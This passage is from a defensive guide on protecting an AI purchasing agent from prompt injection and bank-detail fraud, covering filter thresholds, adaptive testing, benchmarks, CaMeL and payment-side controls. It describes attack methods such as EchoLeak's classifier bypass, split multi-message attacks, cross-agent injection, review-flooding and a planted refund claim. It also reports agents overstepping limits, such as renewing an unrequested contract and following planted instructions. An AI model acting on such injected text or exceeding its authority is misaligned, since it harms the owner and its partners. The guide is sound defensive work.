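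The same reasoning can compare two operating points. On the cards from the web, GPT-5.5 caught two more of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but flagged 12 more of the 282 benign ones. At those rates, with 100,000 messages a day and 1 in 1,000 hostile, GPT-5.5 would catch about 7 more attacks a day and raise about 4,250 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. If each review costs $5, the extra reviews are worth paying for only when a missed attack costs more than about $3,000. The estimate of extra catches depends on only two cards, so this example illustrates the method and is not a reason to prefer either model.

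Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when most of what they see is harmless. One judge in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. It missed 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8 per cent if none does. If reviewers wrongly release a share *e* of the hostile messages they see, quarantine is worthwhile only when the probability that a message is hostile exceeds *R* ÷ (*H* × (1 − *e*)).

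An attacker can also deliberately make review more expensive. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a program that checks the decisions of agents planning machine maintenance. Each decision cost $6.90 in normal conditions, including $3.60 for referrals to people. An attack that forced the program to keep referring decisions raised the cost to $43, all of it for reviews that produced no useful maintenance. Limiting how many messages one unknown sender can place in quarantine would contain this cost.

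Delay before the verdict is a smaller drawback, but it grows with the share of messages that go to an LLM judge. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold for calling slower detectors. The owner can set a time limit and choose the safest setting that meets it, or decide what share of attacks to block and choose the fastest setting that blocks that share.

#### A product that labels

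Mails.ai, an email service for agents, lets its customers decide how to handle suspicious messages. According to *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, its scanner gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and lists the kinds of attack it suspects, but still delivers the message to the customer's software. A score of 0.95 or more adds a quarantine flag. Mails.ai advises customers to hold any message that scores 0.5 or above, or has no score, for human review. If the scanner fails, the message arrives with a score of 0.5 and a note of the failure, so software that follows this advice will hold it.

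This keeps genuine mail from being lost unnoticed, but it gives no protection if the customer's software ignores the score. Mails.ai warns that short, direct requests can also score 0.5 or more, and it publishes no false-positive rate with this advice. A customer asking "Where is my order?" might therefore have to wait for a person, and the wholesaler would have to run the scanner on its own mail to learn how often that happens.

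### Order queries and bank details

The wholesaler should use different thresholds for different kinds of message. Suppose a hostile order query does $50 of harm on average, because the agent that answers it can only look up deliveries. A review costs $5, and blocking a real customer costs $100. With these invented figures, a message should be quarantined for review if its chance of being hostile is above 10 per cent, and blocked if the chance is above 95 per cent. In the first row of the table of flags, a flagged message has a 5.4 per cent chance of being hostile, so the software should label it and let the agent answer. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to 49 per cent and a review is worth the money. The wholesaler therefore needs a high threshold for order queries.

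If a false notice of changed bank details costs the wholesaler $20,000 and a review costs $20, quarantine saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.1 per cent. The review includes a call to the supplier on a number already on file. If one such notice in 200 is false, the chance of fraud is 0.5 per cent, so every notice is above the limit before the filter has run. A low score shouldn't release any of them, since a forged notice need not contain planted instructions, and the threshold for these messages is therefore in effect zero. With fifty suppliers that each change banks once in five years, the wholesaler would make ten calls a year, at a cost of $200.

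The sender must not be able to choose which threshold applies. Otherwise, an attacker could put new bank details at the end of an order query and get the more lenient threshold. The wholesaler's fixed rule for account numbers should run on every message, whatever its subject line, and the software should hold any message it flags.

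## Testing the screen and finding what it misses

The wholesaler's filter classifies a message using its text and perhaps a few details about the sender. But whether a notice of new bank details is safe also depends on facts that the text cannot establish, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks, whether the sender has the right to announce it, and what else the agent will read before it pays.

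Suppose an honest supplier and an impostor send notices with identical wording. A classifier gives both the same score, so at any threshold it flags both or neither. Across many such pairs, the detection rate *d* equals the false-positive rate. If *s* is the share of notices that are false, the formula for precision becomes:

precision = (*s* × *d*) ÷ (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *d*) = *s*

If one notice in 200 is false and one flagged notice in 200 is also false, the flag does not help identify false notices. A better classifier would not fix this, because the text does not contain the evidence needed to tell true notices from false ones.

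### Five kinds of miss

An impostor therefore needs only a polite request based on a false claim. The message thanks the wholesaler for its last order, says the supplier has changed banks and gives the new account number. It contains no instructions to an AI system and no disguised characters. The wholesaler can detect the fraud only by checking the claim against another source, such as by calling the supplier.

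Some instructions are harmful only in context. A request to settle all open invoices today is routine unless someone changed the account on file yesterday. Nguyen and colleagues included attacks of this sort in INFUSE, their October 2026 benchmark. In one, the attacker tells a programming agent to pin a software package to a version with a known security flaw. Developers pin versions all the time, so a filter would need information about the flaw to flag the instruction.

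An attacker can also spread the attack over several messages. On Monday, a message asks the wholesaler to add a second contact at the supplier. On Wednesday, the new contact sends the bank details. Both messages look like ordinary business to a filter that scores each one separately. An LLM judge, even one with no memory of its own, might detect the pattern if the software gave it the whole thread each time. This makes each check slower and gives the attacker more text in which to address the judge.

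The harmful text may not be in the message when the filter examines it. The supposed supplier could link to a page of payment details, wait for the message to pass, and change the page before the agent opens it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents on a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. A filter on incoming messages would not have affected either result, because the agents went to the board themselves.

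The last kind of message the screen misses comes from a genuine sender that an attacker has compromised. If the supplier's own agent announces the false account, the message has the right signature and probably the supplier's usual style. Letting established partners skip the filter would remove the one check that might still catch hostile text copied from the supplier's incoming mail, though many owners are tempted to do it to save time and avoid false alarms.

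Filters do much better with attacks that have to include something detectable, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, forged role markers, invisible text or reused templates. Most of the judges in the SECCARD tests caught nearly all the explicit injections. Attackers who send the same text to thousands of agents tend to rely on these tricks, but someone who has studied one wholesaler and wants to redirect one payment doesn't need them.

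EchoLeak showed that a filter in everyday use can miss even a planted instruction. Aim Security disclosed the flaw, which affected the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. An outsider could email instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop such emails, but the researchers got past it with text that seemed to address a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

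### Messages for the test

To learn which attacks get through, the wholesaler should test the filter and the agent together in an isolated copy of its system, with a payment tool that records requests but moves no money.

The wholesaler should take the harmless messages from its own mail. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, but if the wholesaler receives only ten notices of new bank details a year, the sample will contain almost none. The wholesaler should therefore add every genuine notice from the past few years and report those results separately.

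Each hostile message then needs a harmless control that matches it in sender, length and subject. Otherwise a filter could score well just by flagging everything that mentions a payment. A good control for a planted order to disregard previous instructions is a real supplier's request to disregard yesterday's price list. The control for the false bank notice is a real notice with the same wording, so the filter will misjudge one of the two. The test should instead check whether another part of the system holds the payment.

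Controls also show what the agent does wrong when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Even with its default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra scored 4.3 per cent for unauthorised transactions. A wholesaler that tested its agent only with hostile messages might blame an attacker for such errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran their tasks with and without attacks to measure what the attack added.

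The wholesaler should keep some attack families entirely out of tuning. If it adjusts the threshold on ten wordings of one trick and tests on ten more, a good result shows little about how well the screen catches other tricks. OpenAI took this precaution when it tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, drawing half the prompts in each fixed set from an automated attacker that had supplied none of the training data.

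Small families give weak evidence. If the filter catches all 60 messages in a family, its true miss rate on that family could still be about 5 per cent.

### Testers who may adapt

Testing a filter only on messages written in advance doesn't show how it handles attackers who adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero.

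The wholesaler should therefore ask some testers to try to get a payment through using any wording they like, and let them revise it after each failure. It can tell them how the filter works and show them its verdicts. Real attackers would usually know less, so the result is a cautious estimate of how well the filter works, but a filter that depends on secrecy weakens as soon as its design leaks.

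An attack's success rate depends on which attempts are counted. In the public competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, so the success rate was about 3 per cent of attempts but 13 per cent of submissions. An owner who counts only the messages that testers considered ready would get a rate about four times as high as one who counts every draft, even with the same filter and testers.

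The wholesaler should record how many attempts and hours each tester needed for a first success, and how many alarms the filter raised before it. The alarm count shows how much warning the staff would have had. Testers should also get more than one identity, since a real attacker whose first account is blocked can open another.

Fixed tests are still useful for quickly checking whether an old attack has started to work again, but they measure progress less well as models improve. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 document on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services. In the Astra document, OpenAI retired that section's test because recent models scored too well for it to distinguish between them.

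### What the agent did after the verdict

The wholesaler cares about what the agent does, not whether the filter flags a message. The filter may miss an attack that the agent then ignores, or flag one only after the agent has prepared the payment. The test has to follow each message to the end of the task and record what the agent did with its tools, as INFUSE does.

Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 40 tasks, such as fixing errors, organising files and deploying software, inside isolated containers. They planted 56 kinds of attack in material the agents would come across, including files, settings, archives and command output. They tested 19 models without any defence, for a total of 26,220 runs. A language model judged whether each agent had been compromised, and ordinary software checked for traces such as a stolen file or a changed password. The average attack success rate was 19.6 per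 cent as judged by the language model and 15.4 per cent as measured by the software checks.

The two methods disagreed on 10.8 per cent of all the runs, including those with defences. Only the judge reported an attack in 3,367 runs, and only the software did in 1,022. The researchers read 50 of these cases. In most of those that only the judge reported, the agent had begun to follow the planted instruction without finishing, while in most of those that only the software reported, the agent had done something for the user that happened to look like the attack. A test that used only one of these methods would miss some harm or count some harmless work as an attack.

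The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. They had labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. A majority vote of three judges from different companies found 95 per cent of the compromised runs. The researchers had chosen extra runs on which the judges disagreed, so a single judge may do better on typical ones. Still, a wholesaler that uses a model to score its test should have a person check a sample, including runs that the model called safe.

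Task completion is a poor guide to safety. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time by the judge's count, yet it finished the user's work in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs. The researchers found that the model often treated planted instructions as steps in the job and carried them out with the rest. In the wholesaler's case, the right invoice would be marked as paid even though the money had gone to the wrong account.

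A low attack rate can also mean that the agent stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the judge's results, at 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit had cut off its runs, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of resistance. A filter that blocks most messages would look safe for the same reason, so the test results should include how much legitimate work the agent completed.

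### Repeating the test after a change

The wholesaler's test results no longer apply once it changes the agent's model, even if the filter stays the same. The filter may let through the same messages as before, but the new model may obey more of them, even if it does the agent's work better. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 41.9 per cent on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 (12.6 per cent) than on GPT-5, and less often still on the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4 per cent).

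The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent program used in their main tests, and replayed them in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22 per cent, succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, because they replayed only attacks that had already worked once. But the replay also changed which tools the model could use and how it called them, so a supplier's published test result may not apply to the wholesaler's agent even if both use the same model.

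A full test by human testers after every small update would cost too much. The wholesaler could rerun the fixed messages and controls each time, and bring the testers back when the model, the filter or the set of tools changes. It should add every attack the testers find to the fixed set, and hold back new families of attack for the next round.

### Developers' figures with and without safeguards

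Model developers publish their own tests, and the most useful ones assess the model separately from the protections around it. Anthropic did this for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its models act on web pages. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could combine techniques already known to work.

| Model | Attack success, model alone | With the older safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
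|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards stopped between 5 and 22 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped between 80 and 86 per cent. An owner who knows only that a product has safeguards therefore knows very little about how well it is protected. The older safeguards helped least on Opus 4.5, perhaps because the model already resisted the attacks that those safeguards could recognise.

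In later figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The higher rate without safeguards doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.5, because the tests were different. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in scenarios of the same kind, and perhaps more in others.

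Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that it resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test.

OpenAI's main internal figure for Astra, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an eighteenth of what it had been. But the test used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and the company had also trained Astra against attacks from a GPT-Red system. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with that attacker's methods.

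The security company Gray Swan provided an outside check with 1,810 attacks collected in its competitions. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on Astra with safeguards enabled and reports no Gray Swan figure for the model alone, so the result does not show how much the safeguards contributed.

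Figures from different developers are hard to compare even when the developers use the same testing company. In the results that Schneier on Security reproduced, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent against Sol, rather than 27.0, and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, a tenth of Sol's rate. In OpenAI's figures, Astra's rate was just under a third of Sol's. This suggests that Opus 5 was harder to attack than Astra, but the attacks or settings evidently differed between the two tests. None of these tests used the wholesaler's tools or its suppliers' messages, so they can help it choose a model to try but cannot replace its own test.

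### Is a filter a security boundary?

Supporters of filters argue that they make attackers work harder and alert the owner to attempted attacks. Simon Willison and other critics reply that a filter's verdict is only probable, so a filter cannot be a security boundary, a barrier that holds no matter what an attacker sends. They take little comfort in a high detection rate, because an attacker needs to get only one message through and can keep trying.

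Some filters greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, while others barely change it. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about three attempts on average against Opus 4.8's browser agent without safeguards, and about 200 with them. On the vulnerable tasks that Nguyen and colleagues selected, either of the two chat-safety classifiers would raise the average only from 1.7 attempts to 2.3.

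A filter that misses only 3 per cent of attacks will probably let one through if the attacker can keep trying, and even 200 attempts take little effort if the attacker can generate them automatically. The main obstacle for the attacker is the alarms, provided that the owner acts on them. If the wholesaler blocks a sender after the first flag, that sender gets past the filter only when its first message is one of the 3 per cent. To try again, the attacker needs a new identity, which is easy to get if any new domain will do and much harder if the wholesaler accepts requests only from accounts it already knows.

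But a permanent block after one flag would also shut out honest suppliers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a supplier that sends 1,000 messages a year has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A better response would be to hold the sender's later messages until a person has looked at the flagged one.

The evidence that warnings are useful is stronger, because agents seldom report attacks themselves. In INFUSE, no model explicitly refused more than 1 per cent of the attacks, and in the public competition an attack usually counted as successful only if the agent's reply showed no sign of it. A filter's log may therefore be the only record of an attempted attack. It still won't record a false notice written in ordinary language, and staff may stop reading the alarms if most of them are false.

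The critics are right that screening is not a security boundary. EchoLeak passed a classifier that a large company had built to catch prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences that had looked strong until someone attacked them in earnest. Better models and filters have since greatly reduced the success rates of attacks. Willison (2026) himself quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 the company's least injectable model so far. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. No improvement in detection would help to tell a true notice from an identical false one.

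Retraining a filter on a message it missed does not guarantee that it will catch the next wording. Supporters can fairly answer that other security measures fail too, since thieves steal keys and administrators make mistakes, but some failures have a more reliable fix. For example, replacing a flawed database query with a parameterised one stops every SQL injection through that query, including those nobody has thought of.

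However well its filter does in testing, the wholesaler therefore needs a control outside the model before any payment goes to a new account.

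## Limiting the harm from messages that get through

The remaining controls have to work after the agent has read hostile text. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares this to a change in ordinary computer security about a decade ago, when security teams stopped trying to keep out all malware and began to limit what it could do once it was running.

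### Fewer permissions

The easiest control to add is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The purchasing agent needs to read messages, look up orders and prepare payments to accounts on file. It doesn't need to edit a supplier's bank details, add a payee or replace a contact's phone number, and if it lacks permission to do these things, a planted instruction can't make it do them.

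OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging the remaining risk by the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before a person or another system makes an independent decision. An agent that can pay any account might empty the wholesaler's bank account, while one that can pay only known suppliers can at worst send a wrong payment to a company that the wholesaler can ask for a refund.

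Permission to use a tool can still be too broad. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and renews it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and issuing short-lived credentials for each task.

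Delegation needs a similar limit. In the wholesaler's relay, a request for a summary led to a transfer. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should have only the authority that every party in the chain of delegation holds. Under this rule, the payment agent couldn't have made the transfer, because a request for a summary doesn't include permission to pay. Tallam's policy software applied these limits correctly in every trial and took microseconds per decision, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on working agents.

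McKerchar also advises keeping passwords and keys away from the agent. A separate program can hold the payment key, and the agent can send it a fixed form that contains only a supplier and an amount. A hijacked agent could still enter the wrong supplier or amount, but it couldn't send the key to an attacker.

### Separating untrusted text from sensitive actions

Several permissions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quick test for this. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

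- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which together let an attacker steal data.

The wholesaler's purchasing agent has all three properties. The wholesaler could remove A by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, but messages from a trusted supplier that has been compromised would still get through. It could remove B by cutting the agent off from orders and payments, but then the agent could do little of its work. The most practical choice is to restrict C, so that the agent can read messages and look up orders freely but cannot complete a risky payment alone.

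Splitting the work between a mail agent and a payment agent doesn't satisfy the rule by itself, because the mail agent's summary can include the attacker's request. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by having the mail agent pass on only an invoice number, which ordinary code looks up in the wholesaler's own records.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule addresses the most serious consequences of an injection, but an agent that follows it can still give its owner false information.

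### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, builds this separation into a single agent. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works before adding a check of their own:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program. It sees no outside text.
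2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. That model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values it derived from which others.
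5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, find Bob's email address and send him a meeting time. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never received it. But the instruction might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the plan would then send the message to the attacker. The policy can block that message if the owner has forbidden sending to addresses taken from untrusted text.

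The same kind of policy would let the wholesaler refuse any payment to an account number that came from a message. It would work even if a false notice contained no planted instruction, because it depends only on where the number came from. It would also block payments after a genuine notice, so someone would still have to confirm real changes.

CaMeL offers less protection when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, as when a manager asks it to pay whatever an attached bill says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, and the attack succeeded. CaMeL's original evaluation included a similar case, in which a document directed a payment. CaMeL's designers consider that case outside the threats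 it is meant to stop.

#### Security and lost usefulness

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a run of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL also blocked every attack with policies on, but its usefulness collapsed. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so the plan alone did little to stop that category. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had been more favourable, reporting that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable.

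Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on groups of agents with five models. They switched off the policies, so their results show only how well CaMeL protects the plan. The attack figures come from a version of AgentDojo they adapted for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The figures for lost usefulness come from 112 tasks in a separate benchmark.

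| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, average of five models | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | About −14 points |

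Usefulness falls because the privileged model must write the whole program before it sees any result. An ordinary agent can react to an unexpected reply, but a CaMeL plan may fail. The strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lose less usefulness, which suggests that better planning helps. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

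When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's privileged model never read that record, but its program pasted the summary into the request for a notification agent. The notification agent treated the request as trusted and added sending the email to its plan. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data separately, and its interpreter refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output.

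#### Use in products

In spring 2026, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL. That still appears to be true in late 2026, although some products now use related designs.

The closest is FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and ordinary code checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the model choose its next step as it goes. However, any data source the developer forgets to label counts as trusted, and one untrusted message makes the rest of the run untrusted. If the wholesaler's payment tool rejected untrusted content, opening any supplier's message would block every later payment in that run or send it for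 approval.

Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the browsing agent's actions. Like any LLM judge, it can make mistakes. *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass Amherst, reports that Google's platform for business agents now checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and against rules written in plain language.

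### Checks in the payment system

The wholesaler can enforce a rule outside the model without CaMeL. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for a payment means the payment system. That system never reads the supplier's message, so the message's wording cannot influence it. It can compare the account number with the supplier's record, limit the daily total and hold the first payment to any new account.

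These checks are only as reliable as the record they use. If the agent can edit the supplier's record, an attacker can get the agent to change the account number there first, and the payment will then match. The wholesaler should also hold changes to phone numbers and contacts, because otherwise one message could add a false contact who later confirms the false account. If the payment system cannot reach the record, it should hold the payment.

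The wholesaler's database can enforce similar limits, for example by letting the agent read orders but not delete them. Fixed limits work well for harms that the owner can describe in advance. They work less well against an action that is normally acceptable and wrong only because of what led to it.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, give an example of such an action. An agent was processing a list of refunds that included an order already refunded. Text planted in a tool's reply claimed that the first refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and refunded $3,612.59 a second time. It then finished its report as usual.

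Liu and colleagues propose a review just before any message or tool call that affects the outside world, makes a lasting change or delivers a result. The reviewer sees the original task, the record of what the agent has read and done, and the exact action the agent is about to take. The reviewer must pass or block the action.

Their own reviewer, called PAA, uses a language model to divide the action into parts, such as the operation, recipient and amount. For each part, it traces where the value came from and what led the agent to use it. PAA blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written changes it significantly without justification from the task, and that text either directs the agent without authority or contradicts other evidence. Depending on outside text isn't enough for a block, since agents need such text for their work. A rule that blocked every action that depended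 on outside text would have stopped 84 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. Ordinary code checks that the passages the model quotes as evidence exist.

To test it, the researchers collected 479 successful attacks on the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. This gave 3,112 actions to review. In the table, "caught" is the share of attack-advancing actions that the reviewer blocked, and "false blocks" is the share of other actions it blocked. ARGUS is an earlier reviewer.

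| Reviewer and its model | Claude Code: caught | Claude Code: false blocks | Codex: caught | Codex: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |

ARGUS gives no verdict on final messages, which lowers its detection rate here. On tool calls alone, it caught 75 to 78 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, but still made far more false blocks than PAA.

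With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA wrongly stopped 5 to 7 per cent of the harmless runs that included an outside action or a lasting change, and withheld the finished result in 8 to 14 per cent of all harmless runs. Liu and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do after a block. The test also didn't include attacks on the reviewer itself, although it reads the attacker's text. PAA misses false information that looks like ordinary data and steers the agent, if nothing else in the record contradicts it.

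Any notice of new bank details, true or false, contradicts the account on file, so a reviewer like PAA might block the payment. A block is a good reason to ask the supplier whether the details have changed.

### Confirmation through a separate channel

If the manager approves payments in the same chat as the agent, the agent may describe a payment misleadingly or imitate her approval. McKerchar recommends asking for approval on a separate device. The payment system could send the request to the manager's phone, where she approves it with a passkey, a credential that she unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. Her approval would release a short-lived token for that transaction only. The request should show the recipient, account and amount from the payment system's records rather than the agent's summary.

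Her approval proves that she agreed to the payment, but she also has to check that the account belongs to the supplier. She should call someone the wholesaler already knew at the supplier, on a number saved before the notice arrived. If she replies to the notice, the attacker could answer, as happened in the email campaign against energy companies. She should ask the contact to read out the new account number instead of reading it out herself, because people easily agree to a number that someone reads to them.

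The call can still fail if the attacker has also deceived the contact or taken over the phone line. But the attacker would have to succeed at one of these separately, without knowing whom the manager will call.

### Tired reviewers and restricted agents

McKerchar warns, without giving measurements, that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare ones that are hard to reverse.

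This works well for the wholesaler. If its agent prepares 40 payments a day, someone would have to make about 10,000 decisions a year to approve them all, but only about ten to approve those to new accounts. It works less well for an agent that mostly takes consequential actions, such as one that changes live computer systems all day.

Tight permissions can also make an agent useless. McKerchar says pilot projects have failed for this reason, and OpenAI warns that obstructive controls can push staff towards tools with less supervision. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo show how much usefulness can be lost.

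The best reply to this objection is to restrict only the few actions that can do serious harm. The purchasing agent can still read every message, match invoices to orders and prepare payments to known accounts. It loses only the ability to redirect money, which the wholesaler never needed. The objection remains strong for agents that must explore unfamiliar websites, use private data and act without waiting for approval. Meta accepts that its rule will be hard to apply to some of the most wanted uses, such as background work that human approval would disrupt.

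### The notice of new bank details

Suppose an attacker deceives the supplier's real agent into sending the false notice, so the message passes every check on its sender. It reads like any other business letter, and the classifier gives it a low score. The filter cannot read the account number, which is in a picture inside an attached Word document, so the wholesaler's fixed rule has no number to compare.

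The purchasing agent can read the picture and treats the request as part of its job. It finds an unpaid invoice for $20,000, prepares a payment to the new account and submits a request to update the supplier's record.

The payment system compares the new account with the one on file. They differ, so it holds the payment and leaves the record unchanged. It sends the manager a request showing both account numbers. She calls the supplier's finance office on the number she has used for years, and her contact there says the company hasn't changed banks. She rejects the change, and the system doesn't send the money.

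If the notice had been true, her contact would have read out the same new number, and the supplier would have received its money after a short delay. The wholesaler was safe even though no person or software had recognised the message as an attack.

### After a miss

The filter still missed the message, and the agent may have done something else after reading it. The wholesaler needs records that the agent cannot alter. Drawing on OpenAI's list of what to collect, they should include:

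- the message, its sender, the results of the identity checks and the filter's verdict
- the agent, its task and the person who started it
- each tool call, with its destination and result
- each approval, refusal or hold, and the rule behind it
- anything the agent saved to memory or passed to another agent

The records should leave out or protect private content that investigators don't need. The wholesaler can use the records to distinguish attempts that a control blocked from actions that went through.

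OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs. A token may keep working after the task ends, and a payment already under way may continue after its token expires. The wholesaler should stop the affected task, cancel the tokens its own agent used and suspend the token it issued to the supplier's agent. It should replace any key its agent could have exposed and delete any memory that came from the message. It should then reverse unauthorised changes and add the message to its fixed tests before restarting the agent. If money has left, it should call its bank at once.

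The manager should tell her contact at the supplier what time the false notice arrived and which account it named, so that the supplier can examine its agent and warn other customers. If the wholesaler's agent sent messages to any partners after reading the notice, the wholesaler should tell those partners which messages to distrust and which keys have changed. These warnings should describe the attack without including the hostile text, since a partner's agent may read them first.
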